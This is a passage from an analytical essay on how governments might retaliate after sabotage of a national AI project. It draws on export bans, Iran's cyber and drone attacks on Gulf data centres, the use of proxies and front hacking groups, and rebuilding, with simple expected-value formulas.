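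Such bans only work on companies that still sell something in the country. Nvidia took in about $17 billion from China in its 2025 financial year, 13% of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so China has no sales to block. A ban on foreign chips also hurts the domestic developers who want to buy them, just when a sabotaged project may need replacements.

Export bans can affect companies that sell nothing in the country imposing them but need its materials. On 9 October 2025, China announced wider controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers use. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. In November, after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met, China suspended the new rules for a year.

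Export bans are also hard to confine to their target. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in September 2025, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers ran short of simple chips, and Honda had to halt production at a plant in Mexico, though neither the company nor the country had any part in the dispute.

Detaining staff who are hard to replace puts pressure on a rival state's companies. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had bought, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale. The next month Beijing ordered the parties to undo the deal. In December 2018 China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, nine days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at America's request. It released them in September 2021, within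 hours of the executive's release.

Detention without a genuine criminal case would not qualify as a lawful countermeasure, and it may also backfire. Foreign researchers would avoid the country, and the detainees' government would come under public pressure to free them, which rarely happens when only equipment is damaged.

### Who defends and compensates the firms

Companies own most of the data centres that a state might hit in retaliation, but they can't defend them alone. They can pay for guards, netting and spare servers, but they have to rely on the armed forces to shoot down missiles. American companies also have no legal authority to shoot down drones.

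Russia has put much of the burden of protecting and repairing critical facilities on their owners. In August 2026, after attacks on refineries and warehouses, Putin signed Decree No. 604, under which the government may take temporary control of a critical facility if its owner's drone defences are ineffective or the owner fails to restore it after an attack. Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026) describes the decree as a significant escalation of state intervention. Revenue from the facility then pays for its upkeep, according to Meduza's *Putin signs decree allowing state takeover of Russian infrastructure* (2026). A company whose data centre is bombed by Ukraine could therefore lose control of it to the Russian state.

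The state does offer some help. A December 2025 order lets the military call up reservists to guard critical infrastructure (The Moscow Times, *Putin Authorizes Call-Up of Military Reservists to Guard Critical Infrastructure*, 2025). After the October strikes, the digital ministry also began talks with the Defence Ministry on protecting Yandex's sites. Putin has also ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state. If the army used that capacity, Ukraine would have a stronger legal case for bombing the buildings.

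On 10 October, Yandex passed part of its risk to its customers by changing its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes and other attacks. It also arranged for three competing cloud providers to help customers move. A small business that had lost its records in the fire might therefore get help moving to a new provider but no compensation.

Insurance may not cover the loss either, since ordinary property policies usually exclude war. It is less clear whether that exclusion applies to covert sabotage. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who argued that the Russian attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the next year. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks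 from their cyber policies.

These exclusions give companies a financial interest in whether an attack is attributed to a foreign state. If a data centre fails for unknown reasons, its owner may be able to claim on its insurance, but the insurer may refuse to pay if the government then announces that a foreign state was responsible. A government that needs companies to report suspicious failures and share their logs therefore has good reason to promise them compensation before it names the attacker.

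## Striking other sectors and other countries

Russia and Ukraine could each reach the other's data centres, but many governments that lost an AI project could not reach the attacker's sites, which might be too far away or too well defended. They could still hit a bank, an oil company, a shipping route or a building that the attacker's companies own in a weaker country. Most of the evidence on this kind of horizontal escalation comes from Iran, which turned to hackers in the years after Stuxnet and attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with drones and missiles in 2026.

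### What decides the choice of target

A government comparing targets has to consider how exposed each one is, how much the attacker values it and whether hitting it would create a new enemy. Let *p* be the chance that a strike gets through and *v* the loss to the attacker if it does. Let *q* be the chance that the strike brings another country into the conflict, and *N* what that would cost. The strike is then worth roughly

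$$pv - qN$$

Suppose that a data centre on the attacker's own soil is worth 100 units to it, but a strike has only a 5% chance of success, so the expected damage is 5. A smaller site abroad is worth 20, and a strike there has a 60% chance of success, so the expected damage is 12. If the host country joined the war in response, the retaliating state would lose 80. At a 5% risk of that, the foreign site is the better target, because its net value is 8 (12 − 4), which is more than 5. At a 10% risk, its net value falls to 4 (12 − 8), and the domestic site is better.

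Armed forces protect their own bases first, so *p* tends to be highest for civilian and foreign targets. Hacking also keeps *q* low, because governments rarely go to war over wiped computers.

### Iran's cyberattacks after Stuxnet

On 15 August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased files on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and replaced them with part of a picture of a burning American flag. Oil kept flowing because the production systems ran on a separate network, but Aramco needed more than a week to restore its main internal services. Later that month a virus took down the email and website of RasGas, a gas producer in Qatar. Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, called the attacks probably the most destructive the private sector had seen.

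American officials blamed Iran for Shamoon, and Iran denied it. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the attack and cited Saudi conduct in Syria, Bahrain and elsewhere. Stuxnet was at most a distant cause, since Iran also had more recent grievances. In April 2012 malicious code had wiped computers in its own oil industry, and in July a European embargo on Iranian oil took full effect while Saudi Arabia was pumping more. In a secret memo from April 2013, later leaked, the US National Security Agency noted that Shamoon resembled the attack on Iran's oil industry and credited Iran with learning from it.

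The evidence connecting the attacks on American banks to the nuclear dispute is better. In March 2016 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing seven Iranians of flooding websites with traffic so that customers could not use them. The seven worked for two computer companies on behalf of the Iranian government, including the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The indictment dates the first attacks to December 2011. From September 2012 they came almost every week, usually between Tuesday and Thursday during American business hours. By mid-2013 the hackers had hit 46 companies, most of them financial, on at least 176 days.

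At its peak the traffic reached 140 gigabits per second, up to three times what some banks could handle. Hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online, and the companies spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks. The hackers did not steal account data. One of the seven also broke into the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, but he could not have opened its gate because workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

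A group that claimed the bank attacks said it was protesting against an American film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad, but the film became widely known only in September 2012, nine months after the attacks began. The leaked memo cites intercepted communications as evidence that the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. Those activities include Stuxnet and could also include the killing of scientists. Sanctions may explain why the hackers chose banks, since the SWIFT payments network disconnected many Iranian banks in March 2012.

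If the floods were a reply to Stuxnet, they were hard to recognize as one. They began 13 months after Ahmadinejad admitted that malware had affected the centrifuges, and the hackers used a false name and complained about a film. American officials needed secret intercepts to learn the motive, and bank customers had no reason to connect the attacks with Natanz.

In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, the chief executive of the casino company Las Vegas Sands, suggested that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. On 10 February 2014 hackers wiped thousands of the company's computers, at a cost that press reports put at $40 million or more. A year later James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, publicly blamed Iran. The attack has no visible connection with Stuxnet. The head of an AI company who called for the sabotage of a foreign rival might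 expose the company to a similar attack.

### The strikes on Amazon in March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. According to Asia Times' *What Iran’s Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before.

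AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that customers can keep operating if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Bahrain lost one zone. Water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The outages affected three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 AWS services were disrupted.

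Iran almost certainly meant to hit the sites in the UAE. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre and that Iran had been striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely. However, a junior commander may have chosen the buildings without orders from the top.

It is less clear that Iran meant to hit the data centre in Bahrain. AWS said that a drone had hit close to the site, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. Iran claimed the hit. Kahn's (2026) *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the attackers wanted to learn how such sites helped the enemy's armed forces and spies. This claim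 does not prove intent, because a government that accidentally damages a famous company's building may prefer to say it did so deliberately.

The stated reason, to find out what the computers were doing, is also odd because bombing a data centre is a poor way to learn this. Just Security adds that an attacker must establish that a target is military before striking it. American forces use AWS, but there is no public evidence that they used these buildings. American rules generally require government data to stay in the United States or on military premises.

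The RUSI researchers doubt that Iran knew what was on the servers and suggest other motives. The strikes harmed the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, threatened companies that drive the American stock market, and made people feel the war directly when they couldn't use their banking apps.

### Iran's lists of company targets

On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards and the army. The same day an outlet close to the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets". According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, the list had six sites for IBM, five each for AWS and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Iran had already hit AWS by then, so it cannot have started attacking data centres because of the Bank Sepah strike.

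The Guards named 18 companies at the end of March and accused American technology firms of helping to plan assassinations. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that the Guards told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometre to evacuate. Most of the companies were American, such as Apple, Meta, Tesla and Boeing, but the list also included two Emirati firms, the AI company G42 and Spire Solutions.

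On 3 April, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a video threatening OpenAI's planned $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi (*Iran's Stargate Threat*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Iran continued to make such threats in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Threatened target | Condition or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE | The companies' links with Israel |
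| 31 March | Facilities of 18 companies | One facility for every assassination in Iran after a deadline on 1 April |
| 3 April | The Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi | If the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants |
| October | Cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region | If intense fighting broke out again |
| November | Data centres that American companies were building in the Middle East | If President Trump resumed the war |

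In its threats from 31 March onwards, Iran told Washington what to avoid, which it had not done with the drones of 1 March. In the threat to Stargate, it even matched one kind of infrastructure against another. But Oracle and Apple cannot stop an assassination, so they can only lobby the government that can, or leave the region. The lists are also a poor guide to what Iran would hit. Amazon was missing from the list of 18, although Iran had already struck it and did so again in July.

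### The second strike on Bahrain

A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not last. On 21 July, after ten nights of American strikes, the Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reports that CNBC could not verify this. Satellite images showed extensive damage, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

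Iran's Revolutionary Guards called their strike on an Amazon data center in Bahrain a response to American attacks on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but here it is only repeating an Iranian statement. The Guards also said that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence.

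If the statement about Darkhovin is sincere, Iran retaliated for the loss of part of a technical project by hitting the attacker's property in another sector and another country. That would make this the closest known case to the one that worries AI strategists. However, Iran was under bombardment every night and might have attacked Amazon regardless of what happened at Darkhovin.

### The effect on Amazon and on Gulf investment

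On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for finishing.

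Amazon itself barely suffered. Haranas reports that AWS earned a record $42.2 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that Amazon planned to invest $220 billion that year. The customers who lost data permanently were those who had kept their only copy in the region.

The Gulf states had more to lose, because they were trying to become a third centre of AI alongside the United States and China. In May 2025 the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI taking a fifth of the capacity. By September 2026 OpenAI still had not signed a lease, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), carried by MSN. OpenAI did not comment, so the deal may have stalled for a reason other than the attacks.

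An insurance broker told CNN that some clients were hesitant to build data centres and that some insurers would not cover certain risks. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE has considered putting data centres underground. But the Gulf still has cheap energy and plenty of money, and its governments remain committed to AI. The strikes have probably made the region's AI industry slower and more expensive to build, but have not ended it.

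### Rezaei's threats against cables and AI facilities

In October, Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, extended the threats beyond buildings. He warned that if intense fighting resumed, Iran might attack "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region", according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Two unnamed Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf. One said Iran would also try to prevent repairs.

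Threatening the cables under the Strait of Hormuz would give Iran little leverage over Washington. Less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait, according to an analyst quoted in Al-Monitor's *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Cutting the cables would mainly hurt the Gulf states. The Red Sea cables matter far more, since they carry over 90% of the data capacity between Europe and Asia, but attacking them would harm dozens of countries that have no quarrel with Iran.

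In November Rezaei told CNN that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet". He claimed that hitting the data centres under construction would cause a financial crisis worse than the 1929 crash, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). Amazon's results after losing several sites make that hard to believe. Andreas Krieg of King's College London, quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), takes the threat seriously but thinks causing significant disruption is much easier than systematically destroying the Gulf's digital infrastructure.

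### Economic chokepoints

A state can also retaliate by blocking a route or a material that the attacker depends on. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. Iran closed the strait, and in March 2026 oil rose above $100 a barrel. American drivers paid more for fuel, whereas few of them could have noticed the loss of a data centre in Bahrain. But most of the oil from the strait normally goes to Asia, so the closure also harmed countries that had not attacked Iran.

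Export licences, such as those in China's rare-earth rules of October 2025, give a government more control over whom it harms. A government could use them to retaliate for the sabotage of an AI project without killing anyone, and could restore supplies quickly if it had blamed the wrong state.

Cutting off exports can become less effective with use, though, because the target finds other suppliers. In September 2010, rare-earth shipments from China to Japan stopped while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Beijing denied ordering a ban, and Japan soon released the captain. Japan paid for new supplies from Australia, and over the following decade it cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

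### The American debate of the 1980s

American strategists debated horizontal escalation in the early 1980s, when they feared that the Soviet army could seize Iran's oilfields before American forces arrived in strength. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, argued in 1982 that the United States need not fight only where its enemy chose and could strike Soviet weak points elsewhere. Soviet leaders could then not count on fighting only where they were strong.

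The defence analyst Joshua Epstein criticised the idea in the journal *International Security* in 1983. He and other critics doubted that the Soviet Union had any exposed asset worth as much as the Gulf's oil. Taking Cuba, for example, would not get the oilfields back, and any troops sent there would be unavailable to fight in the Gulf. The Soviet Union could also respond by widening the war itself, perhaps in Europe, where it had a large army.

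The argument continued over the US Navy's plan to attack the Soviet fleet near its home ports if war broke out in Europe. Linton Brooks, a naval officer, defended the plan because he thought the threat to Soviet missile submarines would give Moscow a reason to end the war. Barry Posen, a political scientist, had already warned that attacking those submarines could lead to nuclear war by accident, because Soviet leaders might think they were about to lose their deterrent. No such war took place, so neither prediction was tested.

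### Whether striking elsewhere worked for Iran

Epstein's objection about value applies especially to a race. Destroying Amazon's servers did not repair the damage at Darkhovin. If a saboteur has gained a three-month lead in AI, attacking the saboteur's banks leaves that lead intact, whereas attacking its data centres might cancel it. Retaliation in another sector can only work by deterring the saboteur, or others watching, from future attacks.

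Iran's record gives little sign that striking other sectors or countries deters further attacks. The bank attacks did not prevent the sabotage at Natanz in 2020 and 2021 or the bombing of 2025, and the March strikes on Amazon did not prevent the American attack on Darkhovin in July. A ceasefire did follow within days of Iran's threat to Stargate, but Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which was costing the United States and its allies far more, so nobody can tell how much the threat contributed.

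Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) notes that the Gulf states Iran struck had not explicitly endorsed the war and had privately expressed concern about it, though they hosted American bases. It argues that they had nevertheless taken a side by building their AI industry with American technology. To get American chips, G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei.

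Iran's bombing gave these countries a reason to ask Washington to stop the war, but also to ask for more weapons and help to fight it. Just Security points out that, legally, Iran had begun armed conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain. Earlier experience suggests that a country struck this way does not always join the fight against its attacker. In September 2019, a drone and missile attack briefly halved Saudi oil output. Riyadh and Washington blamed Iran, yet Saudi Arabia did not openly retaliate, and it restored diplomatic relations with Iran in 2023.

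Other countries have become more hostile. France accused the Revolutionary Guards of a cyberattack in October 2026 that disabled refrigeration at hundreds of supermarkets, which Iran denied. The French foreign minister said that France would seek European sanctions and might respond with cyber operations. CSIS has urged the US government to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, and to respond to the first one with decisive force. If the United States adopted that policy, attacking American data centres abroad would no longer be low-risk.

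China's reasons for not attacking targets in the Gulf would differ from Iran's. China buys much of its oil there, and its technology companies are expanding in the region. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese AI project, bombing an American data centre in Abu Dhabi in response would endanger both the oil supply and those companies. China could avoid these risks by refusing rare-earth licences to American companies instead.

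## Retaliating through proxies

Iran hit the Gulf data centres with its own drones and missiles, although it had spent four decades arming groups abroad that could fight for it. A government that has lost an AI project might use such a proxy to hurt the attacker while denying its own part, to avoid provoking a second attack. Since 2024, however, Iran's proxies have often stayed out of its fights or fought their own.

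### What a sponsor gains and gives up

A militia costs a sponsoring state less than an army, and the militia's fighters take the casualties instead of the state's. A militia may also be close to a target that the state's forces cannot reach. But using one creates what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the state (the principal) delegates a task to the militia (the agent), which has different interests and knows more about its own actions than the state does.

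The political scientist Idean Salehyan applied this idea to war in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010). Governments that arm foreign rebels avoid fighting themselves but lose some control over their foreign policy. The rebels may take the weapons and do little, use them in a local feud, or start a fight the sponsor did not want. Sponsors can choose groups that share their aims, monitor them, and cut off supplies if they disobey, but a group with other sources of money can ignore that threat.

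Daniel Byman and Sarah Kreps noted in their work on state-sponsored terrorism that a sponsor's control over a proxy conflicts with deniability. The officers a sponsor sends to keep a militia in line are also evidence of its involvement.

Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) describes three ways states work with hackers. The United States mostly delegates to contractors under close supervision. Iran supports hackers who share its goals and gives them more freedom. Russia has often just tolerated criminals as long as they attack foreigners.

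A rough formula shows when a proxy is worth using. Let *G* be the sponsor's gain from an attack, *s* the chance that the proxy carries it out, and *h* the chance that the victim then punishes the sponsor. *R* is the punishment for an attack of the intended size. The proxy goes too far with probability *o*, which adds *X* to the punishment. The expected value is

$$s\,[G - h(R + oX)]$$

Suppose that *G* is 30 and *R* is 40, so that an open attack would leave the state 10 units worse off. A proxy strikes 60% of the time, and in one attack out of five it goes too far, which adds 100 units to any punishment. If the victim punishes the sponsor 30% of the time, the state gains about 7 units on average. The state loses if that chance exceeds 50%, or 75% if the proxy never goes too far.

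### Iran's allies in 2024

On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The Islamic Resistance in Iraq, a name that several Iranian-backed militias share, claimed the attack. Two days later the strongest of them, Kataib Hezbollah, suspended its attacks on American forces and said that its Iranian friends often objected to escalation. Reuters later reported that Esmail Qaani, the Iranian general responsible for such groups, had flown to Baghdad and told them to stop. Iran could still get the militias to stop their attacks, even though it may not have chosen the timing of this one.

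In April 2024, Iran retaliated for the bombing of its consular building in Damascus mainly with missiles and drones launched from its own territory. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that was then its strongest ally, and groups in Yemen and Iraq added little. Iran wanted Israel to know who was responding, so it had no use for the deniability that proxies provide. In October, it launched a second barrage on behalf of its proxies, to avenge the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas whom Israel had killed.

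### The war of June 2025

When Iran's nuclear sites were attacked in June 2025, Hezbollah did not fire its rockets, which many analysts had regarded as Iran's insurance against such an attack. One of its officials told Reuters on the first day that the group would not start a fight with Israel. The Iraqi militias threatened American bases but did little that anyone could trace to them. The Houthis, who control Yemen's capital and most of its north, fired a few missiles at Israel, as they had been doing over the war in Gaza.

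Hezbollah was weak because Israel had killed most of its commanders the previous autumn and the fall of Syria's government had cut its main supply route. The Lebanese government also wanted to disarm it. The Iraqi militias had seats in parliament and state salaries to lose. The Houthis had agreed to a ceasefire with the United States the month before.

A state that relies on proxies to protect an AI project could face the same problem. An attacker can weaken the proxies before attacking the project, as Israel did, and the surviving proxies will then have strong reasons to stay out.

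### The Houthis in 2026

The Houthis attacked Israel in March 2026 but otherwise largely stayed out of the fighting after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to AP's *Yemen’s Houthi rebels shook up the Mideast with a sudden blitz*. Arab News' *US-Iran deal opens window for Yemen peace* (2026) reported that in June the UN envoy saw an opening for peace in Yemen.

The Houthis resumed fighting in July over their own grievance. They accused Saudi Arabia of bombing Sanaa airport, apparently to stop a flight from Tehran, and declared a naval blockade against the country. On 24 July, a Saudi-led coalition bombed Houthi sites in the port of Hodeidah in what it called a "proportionate" response to attacks on shipping (Arab News, *Saudi-led Coalition Forces in Yemen strike Houthi sites as conflict flares*, 2026). In September, the Houthis seized Yemen's Red Sea coast in less than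 48 hours, including the port of Mocha and islands near the Bab al-Mandeb strait.

Sources disagree about who ordered this advance. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran directed Houthi advance to seize Yemen's Red Sea coast*, a Reuters report, cites two Iranian sources who said Tehran had told the Houthis to escalate against Saudi Arabia and promised money, weapons and senior officers. A third source, an Iranian official, said the Houthis had decided to move on Mocha themselves and that this happened to help Iran. Five military sources on the Yemeni government side said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had directed the campaign, but their side had just lost the coast and had reason to blame the loss on a stronger enemy.

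The best evidence of Iran's role comes from a senior Houthi official, who gains nothing by making his movement look dependent on Iran. He told AP that Iranian advisers, who had previously worked only on strategic planning, were now "present at all levels" and worked with front-line commanders. Iran probably urged the escalation and helped run it, but the Houthis also had their own reasons for wanting to control the coast.

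The Houthis were not fighting all of Iran's enemies. Three days after Mocha fell, they met American officials in Oman and said they would keep the 2025 ceasefire and spare American ships, according to Ynet's *US-Houthi talks focus on Red Sea shipping and Bab el-Mandeb* (2026). Iran and the United States were attacking each other's shipping at the time. A Yemeni official said the Houthis had promised to spare Israeli ships too. In November they offered Saudi Arabia a separate ceasefire. Hürriyet Daily News' *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia* lists terms such as reopened airports and oil money for public salaries, which matter far more to the Houthis than to Iran.

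Militias in Iraq also remained active. A drone, reportedly from an Iranian-aligned group in southern Iraq, hit the Saudi pipeline that bypasses the Strait of Hormuz by carrying oil to the Red Sea, according to RUSI's *The Battle for Bab Al-Mandeb is Becoming a Contest for Regional Power*. It is unclear who ordered the attack.

The Houthi advance also affects the internet. Nearly a fifth of the world's internet traffic passes through the Bab al-Mandeb, which is about 26 kilometres wide at its narrowest, according to the Dominican Republic Post. In February 2024 an American admiral saw little Houthi threat to undersea cables (Demarest, 2024, *Houthi rebels present little threat to undersea cables, US admiral says*). Later that month a cargo ship crippled by the Houthis drifted with its anchor down and probably cut three undersea cables.

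That damage was apparently an accident, and a sponsor cannot easily prevent such accidents. Iran would find it harder to arrange deliberate cuts, because Houthi-run Yemen gets much of its internet access through a cable in the same sea.

### Hackers posing as activists

The groups that claimed the 2012 attacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco presented themselves as activists. Such a group may be a real proxy with its own members and aims, or it may be a front, which is a false name that government employees use. A front lets the state deny involvement without having to control a separate group.

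Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian group but appears to be a front. SecurityWeek notes that researchers had long considered it a cover for Iranian state hackers. On 11 March 2026, Handala claimed an attack that erased data at Stryker, a medical technology company based in Michigan, and called it retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* reports more than 200,000 wiped devices, while Cybersecurity Dive reports thousands and describes the disruption to manufacturing and shipping as brief.

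American prosecutors said that the attack also interfered with emergency care in some Maryland hospitals, where staff had to describe cases over the radio because their usual system was down. If Tehran meant only to punish a company, it did something more provocative by disrupting patient care.

On 19 March, eight days after Handala's claim, the US Justice Department said it had seized four websites and that Iran's intelligence ministry ran them. The FBI linked the sites through shared pages for leaked data, Iranian internet addresses and a common pattern of operations. Two of the sites belonged to an older persona that had leaked Albanian government documents in 2022. A judge authorised the seizure based on the FBI's evidence, but no defendant has challenged that evidence at trial.

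The security firm DomainTools goes further, arguing in *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* that the personas are labels for one hierarchy inside the ministry rather than contractors with some independence. That would leave Iran with little excuse for what they do. In emails to two of Iran's critics abroad, Handala offered $250,000 for the critics' murder and claimed a Mexican drug cartel as its partner, though the partnership may have been a bluff.

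A supposed activist group has also targeted Iran. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing the country, Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, then attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Nobitex confirmed a breach. The analysis firm Elliptic traced more than $90 million to accounts from which nobody could withdraw it, so the hackers had destroyed the money rather than stolen it. The claim about Bank Sepah's data was harder to check, though customers reported trouble with their accounts. Israeli media and many researchers link the group to Israel, which has not confirmed it.

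### When victims accept the pretence

Victims usually suspect the sponsor quickly. They are much less consistent about punishing it.

| Attack | Who claimed it | Whom the victim blamed | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 22, January 2024 | Iraqi militias | The militias, and Iran for arming them | Bombed militia and Revolutionary Guards sites in Iraq and Syria |
| Drone on Tel Aviv, July 2024 | The Houthis | The Houthis and Iran | Bombed Hodeidah |
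| Stryker, March 2026 | Handala | Iran's intelligence ministry | Seized websites; the countries were already at war |
| Attacks on Saudi Arabia, July to September 2026 | The Houthis, for most | The Houthis, with a warning to Iran | Bombed Houthi sites |

In March 2025 President Trump announced that he would treat every shot fired by the Houthis as one fired by Iran, but this changed little. He bombed the Houthis for two months and made a separate ceasefire with them, without striking Iran over their attacks. When he bombed Iran in June, he gave its nuclear programme as the reason.

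The pretence that a state does not control its proxy is useful to a victim that fears a wider war. Saudi Arabia warned Iran through Pakistan in September 2026, and a senior Iranian official said Iran had replied that "Iran does not control the Houthis" (The Straits Times, *Houthis advance along Yemen coast, threaten Saudi oil exports*, 2026). Saudi Arabia limited its air strikes, which Yemeni officials attributed to fear of heavier drone attacks. The United States declined to intervene directly, although Iranian officers were reportedly helping to command the Houthi offensive. A senior Israeli official likewise said that Israel would stay out unless attacked (Ben Ari, *Global trade at risk as Houthis capture Red Sea chokepoint*, 2026).

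Great powers have done the same. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea. American leaders knew and kept quiet, because publicity would have brought demands to attack the Soviet Union.

But a state that suffers enough harm may retaliate against a government that backs or shelters the attackers, even without proof that it ordered the attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda, without having to show that the Taliban had helped plan them. Pretending that a proxy is independent also gives little protection once a war has begun. In March 2026, Israeli officials claimed that air strikes had killed several of the Iranians behind the hacking group Handala, The Record reported.

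Sponsors can try to keep proxy attacks below the level at which the victim stops pretending not to know who is behind them. RUSI thinks Tehran favoured steady escalation without provoking a major American response, but warns that the Houthis "may not be easily reined in". In the formula, *h* rises with the damage, so a proxy that goes too far makes its sponsor's punishment more likely and probably more severe.

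### Contractors, criminals and allies

Neither China nor the United States has a proxy like Hezbollah to use against the other, but China has a large market of hacking companies. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of one of them, i-Soon, and two Chinese police officers. The indictment alleges that i-Soon billed the government roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes it acted on orders, and sometimes it chose its own victims and then looked for an agency to buy the data.

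In a dispute over AI, a state might hire a contractor like that to damage a rival's training run. But a contractor with access to the project could also copy the model weights and sell them, and the sponsor would then have helped a third country or a criminal group obtain a frontier model.

Criminals are cheaper and even harder to control. In July 2024, parcels caught fire at depots of the delivery company DHL in Germany and Britain. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence, which they said had recruited people online to send the parcels. If a parcel had ignited in flight, a few low-paid recruits might have brought down a cargo plane and created a crisis with NATO.

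States can also use commercial ships to hide their role in an attack. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court jailed the Chinese captain of a cargo ship for cutting an undersea cable. Taiwan suspected Beijing, which dismissed the incident as an ordinary accident. The conviction did not establish who, if anyone, had given the captain orders.

The United States has many cyber contractors, but it normally keeps offensive operations under government command, which makes them easier to control but harder to deny. It also has capable allies, such as Israel, its reported partner on Stuxnet. An ally brings skill and reach, but it has its own interests, and the target of the operation can strike the ally's territory in return. Washington would need to decide in advance whether to defend an ally that suffered retaliation for a joint operation.

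Secret retaliation will not deter a rival that does not recognise it as retaliation, but a government can hint privately that it was responsible while still denying it in public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had done something similar at a meeting in Geneva, where their indirect remarks led American officials to conclude that China was linking its intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous, and a rival that had just lost months of AI training might read such a hint as a threat of further attacks.

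## Rebuilding faster and in secret

An attacked government can put its money into its own project, replacing lost chips and moving the work to places the attacker cannot find or reach. Strategists call this reconstitution. Unlike retaliation through militias or hackers, it restores what the attack destroyed. It kills nobody and is much less likely than a missile to start a war, but it can deny the saboteur what it hoped to gain.

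An attack destroys work, but it may also make the victim work harder. Suppose that a project was *W* years from its goal, that the attack adds *s* years of work at the old pace, and that the government then raises the pace by a factor of *m*. The attack delays the project only if

$$s > (m-1)W$$

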